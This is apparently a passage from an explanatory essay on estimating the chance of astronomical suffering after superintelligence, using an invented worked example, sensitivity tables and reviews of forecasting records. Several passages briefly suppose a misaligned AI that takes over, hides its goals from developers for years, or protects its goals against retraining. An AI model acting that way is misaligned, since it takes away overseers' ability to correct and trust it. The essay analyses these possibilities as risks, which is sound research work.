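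Sceptics doubt that any society could be so stable. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his own argument that this may be the most important century in history. He says his original discussion was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues have since written a detailed report, but nobody can test a prediction that spans millions of years.

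Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to keeping values stable. If one of several powers refuses to change, others may overtake it, so stable values require either dominance or an agreement that every power can enforce. A ruler would also have to solve alignment well enough to trust AI systems with his regime. If he failed, his AI might take over and pursue something else. He also might not want permanence, since it would prevent him from changing his mind.

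These objections are stronger against the claim that a regime could last trillions of years than against the weaker claim the worked example requires. A regime that controlled a thousand stars might need only decades to cause astronomical suffering. A regime could also meet the example's one-in-ten test for lock-in without being able to last forever.

### Outcome chances and timing in the worked example

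All the figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation behaves.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A: accountable institutions | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B: a small human group | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C: one misaligned AI | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| D: several rival powers | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Share of the risk decided before superintelligence | 20% | 60% |

The chance of A is the same in both columns because two effects cancel out. A slow takeoff gives accountable institutions more time to keep control, but it also makes them more likely to face comparable rivals, and those cases count as D.

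B and C are each half as likely in a slow takeoff, because would-be dictators lose the advantage of surprise and developers have more chances to discover that an AI has the wrong goals. Neither probability falls further, because a group can also take power gradually and a capable AI might hide its goals for years. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so he would choose a much higher value for C, while someone who sees AI as just a tool would choose one near zero.

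D rises from 0.10 in the fast case to 0.35 in the slow case because rivals have more time to catch up. The 0.10 allows for a very close race or a weaker power that can defend itself. D stays well below one half in the slow case because governments favour particular developers and compound growth helps whoever is ahead.

The last row splits the risk by when lock-in happens. In a fast takeoff, most of the decisive events happen after superintelligence arrives, because it follows human-level AI by only weeks or months. The share locked in before superintelligence is still 20% because a regime could entrench itself before takeoff begins. A misaligned AI's goals may also form before it becomes superintelligent, but that doesn't count as lock-in while people still have a good chance of stopping it.

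A slow takeoff gives rulers, companies and armies years to build powerful AI into institutions that later resist change, so the example puts 60% of the risk before superintelligence. It puts the other 40% afterward because the strongest tools for permanent rule and the settlement of space probably come later. The example uses the same split for all four outcomes, although entrenched rule by a small group probably tends to lock in earlier than a war between superintelligent rivals.

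## The full calculation and the inputs that dominate it

The last inputs are the probabilities of the four outcomes. All the values in this table are invented, so the results show how the calculation behaves and are not a forecast.

| Outcome | Chance, fast takeoff | Chance, slow takeoff | i | d | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accountable institutions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0 |
| B: a small human group | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
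| C: one misaligned AI | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| D: several rival powers | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The chance that digital minds can suffer, m, is 0.5 throughout.

### From the inputs to a total

The middle column of the next table shows the value of the expression in the formula's square brackets. Multiplying that value by m and by the chance of the outcome gives the outcome's contribution to P, in percentage points.

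| Outcome | Calculation | Chance if digital minds can suffer | Contribution, fast | Contribution, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.98 × 0.999 | 2.1% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 | 7.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| C | 1 − 0.95 × 0.995 | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| D | 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97 | 8.8% | 0.44 | 1.54 |
| **Total (P)** | | | **2.5%** | **2.8%** |

Each total is then divided between the periods before and after superintelligence. In the fast case, 20% of the risk (0.5 percentage points) becomes very hard to avert before superintelligence arrives, and the other 2.0 points come afterwards. In the slow case, 60% comes before, which gives 1.7 points before and 1.1 after. Someone who thinks fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely would get a total of 2.6%, with 1.1 points before and 1.5 after.

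Changing the takeoff speed changes the total by about a tenth, but more than triples the risk people face before superintelligence. That increase comes almost entirely from the assumed shares of 20% and 60%.

### Why the total hardly depends on speed

It helps to add up the risk by path instead of by outcome. Incidental suffering contributes 1.9 points in both cases. Deliberate suffering contributes slightly more in a fast takeoff (0.45 points against 0.38), because dictators are more likely to win. Conflict contributes 0.15 points in a fast takeoff and 0.53 in a slow one. (The paths overlap slightly, so these figures add up to a little more than the totals.)

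The 1.9 points are the same in both cases only because of the example's inputs. Outcome A has a 40% chance at either speed, and i is 0.05 in each of the other three outcomes, so the chance of incidental suffering doesn't depend on which of those three happens. A reader who thinks a misaligned AI would rarely use minds that suffer would give outcome C a much lower i, and would then find that a slow takeoff adds more to the risk.

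### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one kind of input and leaves everything else at its central value. The alternatives are invented too.

| Change | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| m at 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| m at 0.9 | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| All i divided by 10 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| All i times 5 | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| All d divided by 10 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
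| All d times 5 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| k at 0.003 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| k at 0.15 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The highest values of i, d and k are each fifty times the lowest, so their effects can be compared directly. Across that range, i changes the total in a fast takeoff almost thirteenfold, while d only doubles it and k makes little difference. In a slow takeoff, k doubles the total.

The range for m is only ninefold, and m can't go much higher because it is a probability. But m multiplies the whole sum, so lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 would reduce the risk fiftyfold. The same cut in every i would not reduce the risk from the other two paths.

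The probabilities of the four outcomes have a limited effect on P. With the other inputs at their central values, P would be 1.0% if outcome A were certain and 4.4% if D were certain, so even knowing for sure who will hold power would change the estimate by a factor of only about four at most.

### When a slow takeoff is more dangerous

Compared with a fast takeoff, a slow one makes B less likely by 10 percentage points and C by 15, and makes D more likely by 25. It is more dangerous overall only if D is worse than the mixture of B and C that it replaces. The average chance of astronomical suffering in that mixture, if digital minds can suffer, is

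(10 × 7.85% + 15 × 5.475%) / 25 = 6.4%

Without any conflict, the chance in D would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or just under 6%. Rival powers would then be slightly safer than the outcomes they replace, since they can restrain each other's cruelty. To find the value of k at which the two speeds are equally dangerous, we set

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × (1 − k) = 0.06425

which gives k = 0.005. In this example, a slow takeoff is therefore the more dangerous one only if k exceeds about 0.5%. The crossover doesn't depend on m, which multiplies both totals, or on outcome A, which is equally likely at both speeds.

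If k were zero, a slow takeoff would be safer by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but if k is 15%, it is more dangerous by 1.7 points. Someone who accepts the other inputs but is unsure about conflict therefore has more reason to worry about a slow takeoff than to welcome it.

She may not accept these inputs. If rulers in B were five times as likely to cause astronomical suffering deliberately, the crossover would rise to 5.4%, above the example's central k of 3%, and a fast takeoff would be more dangerous than a slow one. If a slow takeoff took all 25 points from C and none from B, it would be more dangerous even without conflict. The 0.5% threshold therefore depends on the inputs, and anyone can repeat the calculation with their own.

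### Changing two inputs together

Someone who changed only one input at a time would not see the crossover between fast and slow takeoff. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles on the value of being able to delay, expand or abandon an investment, and found that most relied on changing one input at a time. They point out that this misses joint effects even in a formula as simple as price times quantity.

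One remedy is to vary two inputs together in a table. This table varies m and i in a fast takeoff, again with invented values.

| | All i divided by 10 | Central i | All i times 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.1 | 0.16% | 0.49% | 1.99% |
| m = 0.5 | 0.78% | 2.46% | 9.95% |
| m = 0.9 | 1.41% | 4.44% | 17.9% |

The results now range from 0.16% to 17.9%, a factor of more than a hundred, although neither input alone changes the total by more than a factor of thirteen. Two forecasters who agree about takeoff, dictators and wars between AI systems could still arrive at the two extremes in this table because they disagree about digital minds.

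Sixteen inputs make 120 pairs, too many to draw up a table for each. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend global methods, which vary all the inputs at once, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations, and then calculate how much of the variation in the result comes from each input. If the nine results in the table are equally likely, about 51% of their variance comes from i alone, 27% from m alone, and 22% from the interaction between them, which separate tests of each input would miss.

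### Weighing the paths by severity

P counts every future above the threshold equally, whether it exceeds the threshold by a factor of two or a billion. Someone who wants to reduce suffering cares about the expected amount, which means multiplying each path's probability by the suffering it would cause and adding the results.

Suppose deliberate suffering and suffering through conflict are both w times as bad as incidental suffering, counting the number of minds, how long they suffer and how intensely. Before multiplying by m, the chance of incidental suffering is 3.8% at either speed. Deliberate suffering and conflict together have a chance of 1.19% in a fast takeoff and 1.815% in a slow one. They account for more than half of the expected suffering if

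w > 3.8 / 1.19 = 3.2 (fast), or w > 3.8 / 1.815 = 2.1 (slow)

The next table shows how the expected suffering divides between the paths in two assumed cases, one where they are equally severe and one where w is 10.

| Path | Fast, equal severity | Fast, w = 10 | Slow, equal severity | Slow, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 76% | 24% | 68% | 17% |
| Deliberate | 18% | 57% | 14% | 35% |
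| Conflict | 6% | 19% | 19% | 48% |

This changes which input matters most. The probability of the event depends most on the path value i, but with w at 10, the expected amount of suffering depends most on d in a fast takeoff and k in a slow one. A dispute over whether k is 1% or 5% hardly matters to someone estimating P for a fast takeoff, but it could decide where a donor who expects a slow takeoff should give money. Both amounts remain proportional to m.

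A ratio of 2 or 3 is small compared with the differences in scale that s-risks involve, and people who want suffering can choose the minds that suffer most. But w could also be below 1, because a whole economy might run on miserable workers, while a ruler's revenge or a threat that is carried out might barely pass the threshold. Nobody has measured w, so we are quite unsure which path dominates, even if the chances in the example are right.

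Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, asks a more general version of this question. He suggests treating the amount of future suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and what they value. Such a product tends to follow a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The wider the curve, the larger the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst futures. If one standard deviation multiplies the amount by 2.7, the worst 1% of futures contain about 9% of the expected suffering. If it multiplies the amount by 20, they contain about 75%. One of Baumann's possible criteria for saying that extreme outcomes dominate is that the worst 1% contain more than half, which happens once a standard deviation multiplies the amount by more than about ten.

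Baumann doesn't know how wide the distribution is. War deaths are heavily concentrated in the worst wars, which supports a focus on extreme cases, but he finds weaker support in the suffering humans cause today. He also considers it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale, which is a reason to choose a low k. He recommends that a significant share of resources go to the worst cases and the rest to other cases.

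Even if the worst 1% of futures did contain most of the suffering, they might have little in common. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with word frequencies. In a standard collection of American English, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text, but 135 is still a lot of words. The worst futures could also involve many different rulers, conflicts and accidents. If so, a measure that slightly reduces all of them might prevent more suffering than one aimed at a single scenario.

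### Why the mean is higher than the median

So far, each calculation has used a single value for every input. A forecaster who can't decide between the three values of i in a fast takeoff has three possible totals, 0.8%, 2.5% and 9.9%. If she thinks they are equally likely, the median is 2.5% but the mean is 4.4%. The highest total is more than 7 points above the middle one, while the lowest is less than 2 points below it, so uncertainty in both directions raises the mean.

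A person making a bet should use the mean, as with Kokotajlo's range for sign errors. If she enters her median for each input when she thinks the true value could easily be ten times higher or lower, her P will usually be too low.

The mean can be far larger than the median when the uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) asked why we see no signs of alien civilisations when calculations suggest there should be many. They picked a published estimate at random for each factor in the Drake equation and multiplied the estimates together. Over many repetitions, the mean number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy was 53 million and the median was 100. About 30% of the results were below one, so finding no other civilisations in our galaxy would not be very surprising.

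"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example. Suppose that intelligent life arises around a star only if nine things happen, and that the chance of each could be anything from 0 to 20%. Using the midpoint of 10% for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance of finding none would be practically zero. But if the nine chances are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

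### Bates's analysis of AI catastrophe

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, applied this method to the chance that an AI escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. Bates started from a 2021 model by Joseph Carlsmith in which six conditions must all hold, including strong incentives to build advanced AI and a failure to contain it. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for a probability for each condition. The calculation then drew one person's answer at random for each condition and multiplied the six answers, and this was repeated 5,000 times.

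The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, far below the 18.7% that comes from multiplying together the average answers to each question. About 51% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that this particular risk is probably low.

However, the 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*, which is calculated by converting each of the n results from a probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, and converting back. The ordinary mean of the same simulations is about 9.6%, six times as high, and the median is just under 3%. The 18.7% also comes from geometric means of odds, one for each question. When Bates used ordinary means for the questions instead, their product was 9.7%, almost the same as the mean of the simulations, as expected, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means.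 Most of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from the choice of average.

Several readers objected to using the geometric mean for betting. One imagined a person whose chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. She should accept if the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, because her overall chance of winning is 25% and she gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only about 9%, which would lead her to refuse. The geometric mean can still be a sensible way to combine forecasts from different people, as some of these readers accepted.

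Another reader explained why the solution to the alien puzzle doesn't carry over directly. The average number of civilisations can be 53 million even when there is a substantial chance that there are none. But if a single event has either a 3% or a 33% chance, each equally likely, its overall chance is the average of the two, 18%, so the average isn't misleading.

Bates replied that every average leaves out something useful, using the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns from a builder that houses wired by one local electrician have a 50% chance and all the others about 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because a very dangerous house needs completely different precautions from a safe one. Likewise, learning whether m is nearer 0.1 or 0.9 could be valuable even to someone whose average is 0.5. But this helps only if the possible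 worlds differ in something real that people could discover, since a 50% estimate could also come from someone who knows all the relevant facts and is waiting for a coin to land.

To see which questions would be most worth answering, Bates compared the simulations with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%. The chance that people would have strong incentives to build advanced AI did very little to distinguish the two groups, because nearly everyone had put it close to 100%. The difficulty of alignment and the chance of containing a hostile AI distinguished them much better. For the same reason, an input that every forecaster agrees on can be essential to an s-risk estimate without explaining any of the disagreement between forecasters' estimates.

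In Carlsmith's model, any one very unlikely step makes the whole catastrophe very unlikely. Only a very low m has that effect in the worked example, because the paths are alternatives. One high path value makes P high unless m is low, so uncertainty about the paths widens the range mostly upwards.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

Drawing each answer from a different person assumes the inputs are independent. The contest version of Bates's essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". A reader illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance, so her total is one in a million, while Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 94%. Their totals average 47%. If we instead pick one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because most combinations include several of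 Aida's low numbers.

The real survey showed a milder version of this. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%, though missing answers may account for some of the difference. It isn't obvious whether it is better to keep each person's answers together or mix them with other people's. Mixing may remove a bias if the pattern only reflects some people's general pessimism, but it destroys information if the steps depend on a common cause. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related argument about a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe. For someone with no evidence either way, the relations between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

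The nine results for m and i show the same effect. If the two inputs are independent and all nine combinations are equally likely, the mean is 4.4% and the median is 2.0%. If low values of m always occur with low values of i, and high values with high, only the three results on the diagonal remain (0.16%, 2.46% and 17.9%), and the mean rises to 6.8%. The probability of each of the two most extreme results rises from one in nine to one in three.

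There is good reason to expect such a link, because someone who thinks experience depends only on computation will find it easier to believe both that digital minds can suffer and that ordinary working programs do. But the link could also run the other way, because i is conditional on digital minds being able to suffer. A sceptic who puts m at 0.1 might say that if digital minds can suffer after all, she would have to take the suffering of ordinary programs seriously too, and so give i a high value. If low values of m went with high values of i, and high with low, the mean would be only 2.0%.

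## How such estimates go wrong and how to check one

Treating linked inputs as independent is one of several common mistakes in estimates like these. A reader can't find any of these mistakes from the final number alone, so it makes sense to ask for the inputs first.

### Multiplying and adding

Suppose a disaster requires ten steps, and each has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The disaster then has about a 60% chance. But many people are uneasy about giving 95% to any future event and would give each step 80%, which looks just as reasonable but lowers the product to about 11%. Critics call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Multiplying is the right method, but it compounds small errors in the same direction.

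Typical signs of a faulty estimate are a long list of steps with none above 90%, or a step the disaster doesn't require. One check is to merge two neighbouring steps and estimate the merged step directly. If the answer is far from the product of the two, at least one number is wrong. Another is to raise every step by the same proportion and see how much the result changes. In the worked example, k is a product of four factors, and multiplying each by 1.5 raises k from 3% to 15%.

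An estimate based on a short list of conditions can go wrong too. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of human extinction and similar catastrophes. Two of these were estimates of the chance that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which requires a laboratory infection and a failure of biosecurity, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

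The opposite error is common in arguments that there are many ways for things to go wrong. In an invented example, an author lists twenty scenarios, gives each a 1% chance and adds them up to 20%. If the real chances are nearer 0.3% each, and the twenty scenarios describe only ten different futures, the total is about 3%. A dictator who tortures uploads, a theocracy that builds a digital hell and a regime that punishes dissidents forever may be one future described three times. A reader can test for this by splitting one scenario into two and checking whether the author's method gives a higher total. It shouldn't, because describing a future in more detail doesn't make it more likely.

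Assuming independence makes a disaster that needs several linked steps look too unlikely, and one that could happen through any of several linked paths look too likely. One way to find such links is to imagine learning the true value of one input and see which other estimates you would change. Someone who learned that accountable institutions were ignoring the suffering of digital workers would expect dictators to ignore it too, so the four values of i should rise or fall together.

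### Numbers that answer a different question

Forecasters also go wrong by using the answer to one question as the answer to another. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's panel of AI experts, the institute revised its report after critics found an error of this kind. It involved a *metaprediction*, a forecast of what other people will judge to have happened. If 80% of a panel will say that progress was rapid, a good metaprediction is 80%, but that is not the probability of rapid progress.

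Time periods are also easy to confuse. A 10% chance by 2100 is only about 1.4% per decade if the yearly risk stays constant, and the risk in the decade after superintelligence could be very different. An s-risk estimate should state four things for every input: what counts as the event, the deadline, whether the suffering must have occurred by then or only become hard to avert, and the assumptions behind the number. If two inputs differ on any of these, their product has no clear meaning.

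### Vivid stories, aversion and copying

A detailed story often feels more likely than a general claim, although each added detail can only make it less likely. The uploaded woman in *Black Mirror* is easier to picture than "a firm neglects the welfare of its software", but the general claim includes her case and many others. An estimator can check for this error by assigning a probability to the general claim before hearing the story, then confirming that the story gets a lower one.

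Aversion, by contrast, lowers estimates. Some people can't bear to think about endless torture for long enough to estimate its probability, and others lower their numbers to avoid sounding like cranks. Beard and colleagues mention a researcher who estimated the risk of nuclear war and openly chose his evidence so as not to appear alarmist. One way to detect this bias is to estimate the probability of a dull equivalent, such as somebody filling the computers around a thousand stars with a harmless but pointless program. If that seems much more likely than somebody filling them with miserable minds, there should be a reason for the difference, such as doubt about m, beyond the second idea being horrible.

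Social pressure can also affect an estimate. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, observes that people in this debate rarely change their minds about anything big unless their friends do. He thinks this is often a sensible response to weak evidence on both sides. However, it makes agreement within a group less informative.

Copying is hard to detect from the numbers alone. Suppose one researcher publishes a guess of 5%. A second would have said 1%, but moves up to 3% out of respect for the first. A third sees both estimates and settles on 4%. All three now seem to agree, mostly because of the first guess. To reduce this effect, Aird offers readers of the *Database of existential risk estimates* a blank spreadsheet so they can record their own numbers before they see anyone else's.

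A copied estimate of s-risk is only as good as the original guess, because no market could pay out on an s-risk. Where a market price does exist, copying it can be sensible. *The Copier Line* analyses 527 forecasters who saw a market price before answering on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people. Of these, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. A reader can check s-risk estimates by tracing each number to its origin and counting the separate lines of reasoning. Daniel's and DiGiovanni's comparisons with extinction, for example, both come from the Center on Long-Term Risk, although they differ enough that neither looks like a copy.

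### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives only the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for risks such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose someone claims that the chance of astronomical suffering is one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. The answer then depends on how likely the event is if the argument fails. If that chance is also 1%, the calculation is

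0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101

or about 1 in 9,900, a hundred times the original claim. Almost all of it comes from the second term. The values in the left column are invented:

| Chance of the event if the argument is unsound | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

The chance that the argument is flawed is probably higher than 1%. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. They also cite a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, where about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding or copying. An argument about superintelligence and digital minds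 depends on much less settled theory than the research in those journals.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model fits the problem and whether the calculations are correct. In the worked example, the theory includes ideas about consciousness and bargaining, the model is the division into four outcomes and three paths, and the calculations are simple enough to repeat by hand. Most of the doubt therefore concerns the theory and the model. Because m already allows for some of the uncertainty about consciousness, a reader who lowers the estimate again for that uncertainty could count it twice.

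An obvious objection is that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but a claim of one in a million leaves almost no room for the true value to be lower. For a moderate estimate, the correction can go either way. Suppose a model gives 2.5% and has a 30% chance of being unsound. If the event has a 0.5% chance when the model is unsound, the overall estimate falls to 1.9%, but if it has a 10% chance, the estimate rises to about 4.8%. (These figures are invented too.)

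A second, independent argument helps a lot. If two arguments both put the risk at one in a million and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, the overall risk is about one in 500,000. But two arguments that both assume programs can't feel anything would both fail if that assumption were wrong.

### How well forecasters have done on AI

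In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 participants, including subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

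The participants overestimated how fast green hydrogen and carbon capture would advance, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

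Later forecasts had similar problems. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was only five problems out of fifteen. In spring 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. An Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

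It is unclear how to correct for this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions that some experts see the misses as one large error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together and a single mistake about the pace would throw off many forecasts. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly for AI. Some results are better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that forecasts on about a million questions across four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

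This record is only weak evidence about how well people can forecast astronomical suffering. The questions were mostly about what machines can do, and they had clear answers within a few years. An s-risk estimate also depends on who gains power, how rivals bargain and whether programs can suffer, and forecasters may never learn whether they were right about the last of these. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose view of those risks to trust.

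If forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, superintelligence will probably arrive earlier than they expect. That is a reason to raise the chance that somebody builds it soon, and perhaps the chance of a fast takeoff. But P is conditional on superintelligence arriving, and in the worked example P is nearly the same for fast and slow takeoffs.

Asking an AI for a second opinion won't solve the problem yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would follow if a particular party won an election. Every input after m in the worked example is a conditional question. The institute's researchers also said that an AI asked to adopt the view that progress will be fast just raises all its estimates about AI, without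 working out what that view implies.

### Whether to use a number at all

*Pascal's mugging* is a thought experiment about tiny chances of enormous gains or losses. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the offer until even a minute chance that he is honest gives the deal a positive expected value. Critics worry that arguments about s-risks work the same way, letting anyone justify almost any demand by describing enough suffering.

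*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies, about AI disasters in general, that the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny. This is a good answer for someone who puts the risk of astronomical suffering at 1%, which is higher than many risks people insure against, but it doesn't help someone who puts it at one in a billion. She could instead limit how much any outcome counts, but then suffering beyond the limit would add nothing. Or she could insist that a claim becomes less likely at least as fast as its stakes grow. The model-error argument makes such tiny probabilities harder to defend, although she may think the event almost impossible even if her argument for the tiny probability is wrong.

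A deeper objection is that the evidence is too thin to support any exact number. On this view, a reasonable person should hold a range of probabilities, or none. The earlier table for m and i ran from 0.16% to 17.9%. If a project is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, that whole range supports it. With a threshold of 1%, the range doesn't settle whether the project is worthwhile, and choosing its midpoint would only hide that. Possibilities that nobody has thought of make this worse, because it isn't obvious how much probability to reserve for them.

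DiGiovanni discusses the related problem of *cluelessness*, where the long-term effects of an action depend on so many unknown factors that nobody can tell whether it makes s-risks more or less likely. The worked example has a small case of this, since slowing takeoff raises the risk if k is above about 0.5% and lowers it otherwise. DiGiovanni first replies with the earlier point about persistent states, which requires predicting only near-term effects. He adds that people could leave future generations better able to deal with s-risks, for example by promoting norms against taking chances with immense suffering. But he accepts that it may be very hard to tell which states are dangerous.

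*Big Bang, Low Bar* offers a practical reply by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with rough and contested probabilities. That justifies making an estimate, but not treating it as accurate to two digits. For many decisions, the range and the inputs that produce it are more useful than a single number.

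Nielsen objects that a "probability of doom" doesn't show how much the outcome depends on what people do. He became frustrated when he heard employees of AI companies use the phrase as if their own choices made no difference. Separate estimates for different choices would show this dependence. With invented inputs again, P is 2.8% in the slow-takeoff case. If surrogate goals cut k to a fifth, P falls to 2.4%, and if better design also halves every i, it falls to 1.4%. Someone choosing a policy needs to know the difference between these estimates. People who give an estimate without mentioning policy usually assume that efforts to reduce risks will continue at about the current level. Beard and colleagues suspect that this assumption generally overstates the danger, though economic growth could also make the world more fragile.

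### What should change an estimate

It helps to decide in advance which observations would change which inputs, because almost any news can seem to confirm an existing view. The directions in this table apply if everything else stays the same.

| Observation | Input and direction |
|---|---|
| Theories that tie experience to computation correctly predict new results in people and animals | m up, probably i too |
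| Strong evidence that experience requires living tissue | m down |
| A reliable test for suffering in software, and a cheap way to remove it | i down |
| Firms run detailed simulations of animal evolution on a large scale | i up |
| Legislators correct a law that neglected digital minds | i in outcome A down |
| A few people gain control of a leading AI and of the forces that could stop them | Chance of B up |
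| A leading AI protects its own goals against retraining | Chance of C up |
| Spiteful behaviour survives normal safety training | d in C and D up |
| Several developers or countries stay level as AI improves | Chance of D up |
| Rivals can verify each other's commitments | f and e down, perhaps t up |
| Someone uses the suffering of digital minds as a threat | t and h up |
| Powerful AI systems adopt surrogate goals, and rivals believe them | h down |
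| AI research keeps accelerating without more chips or staff | Chance of a fast takeoff up, share of the risk before superintelligence down |

Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. Suppose a forecaster has m at 0.5 and sees a result that is three times as likely if digital minds can suffer as if they can't. Her m rises to 0.75, and P in the fast case rises from 2.5% to 3.7%. A chatbot's complaint of pain should hardly change m, because a system trained on human writing might produce such complaints whether or not it feels anything.
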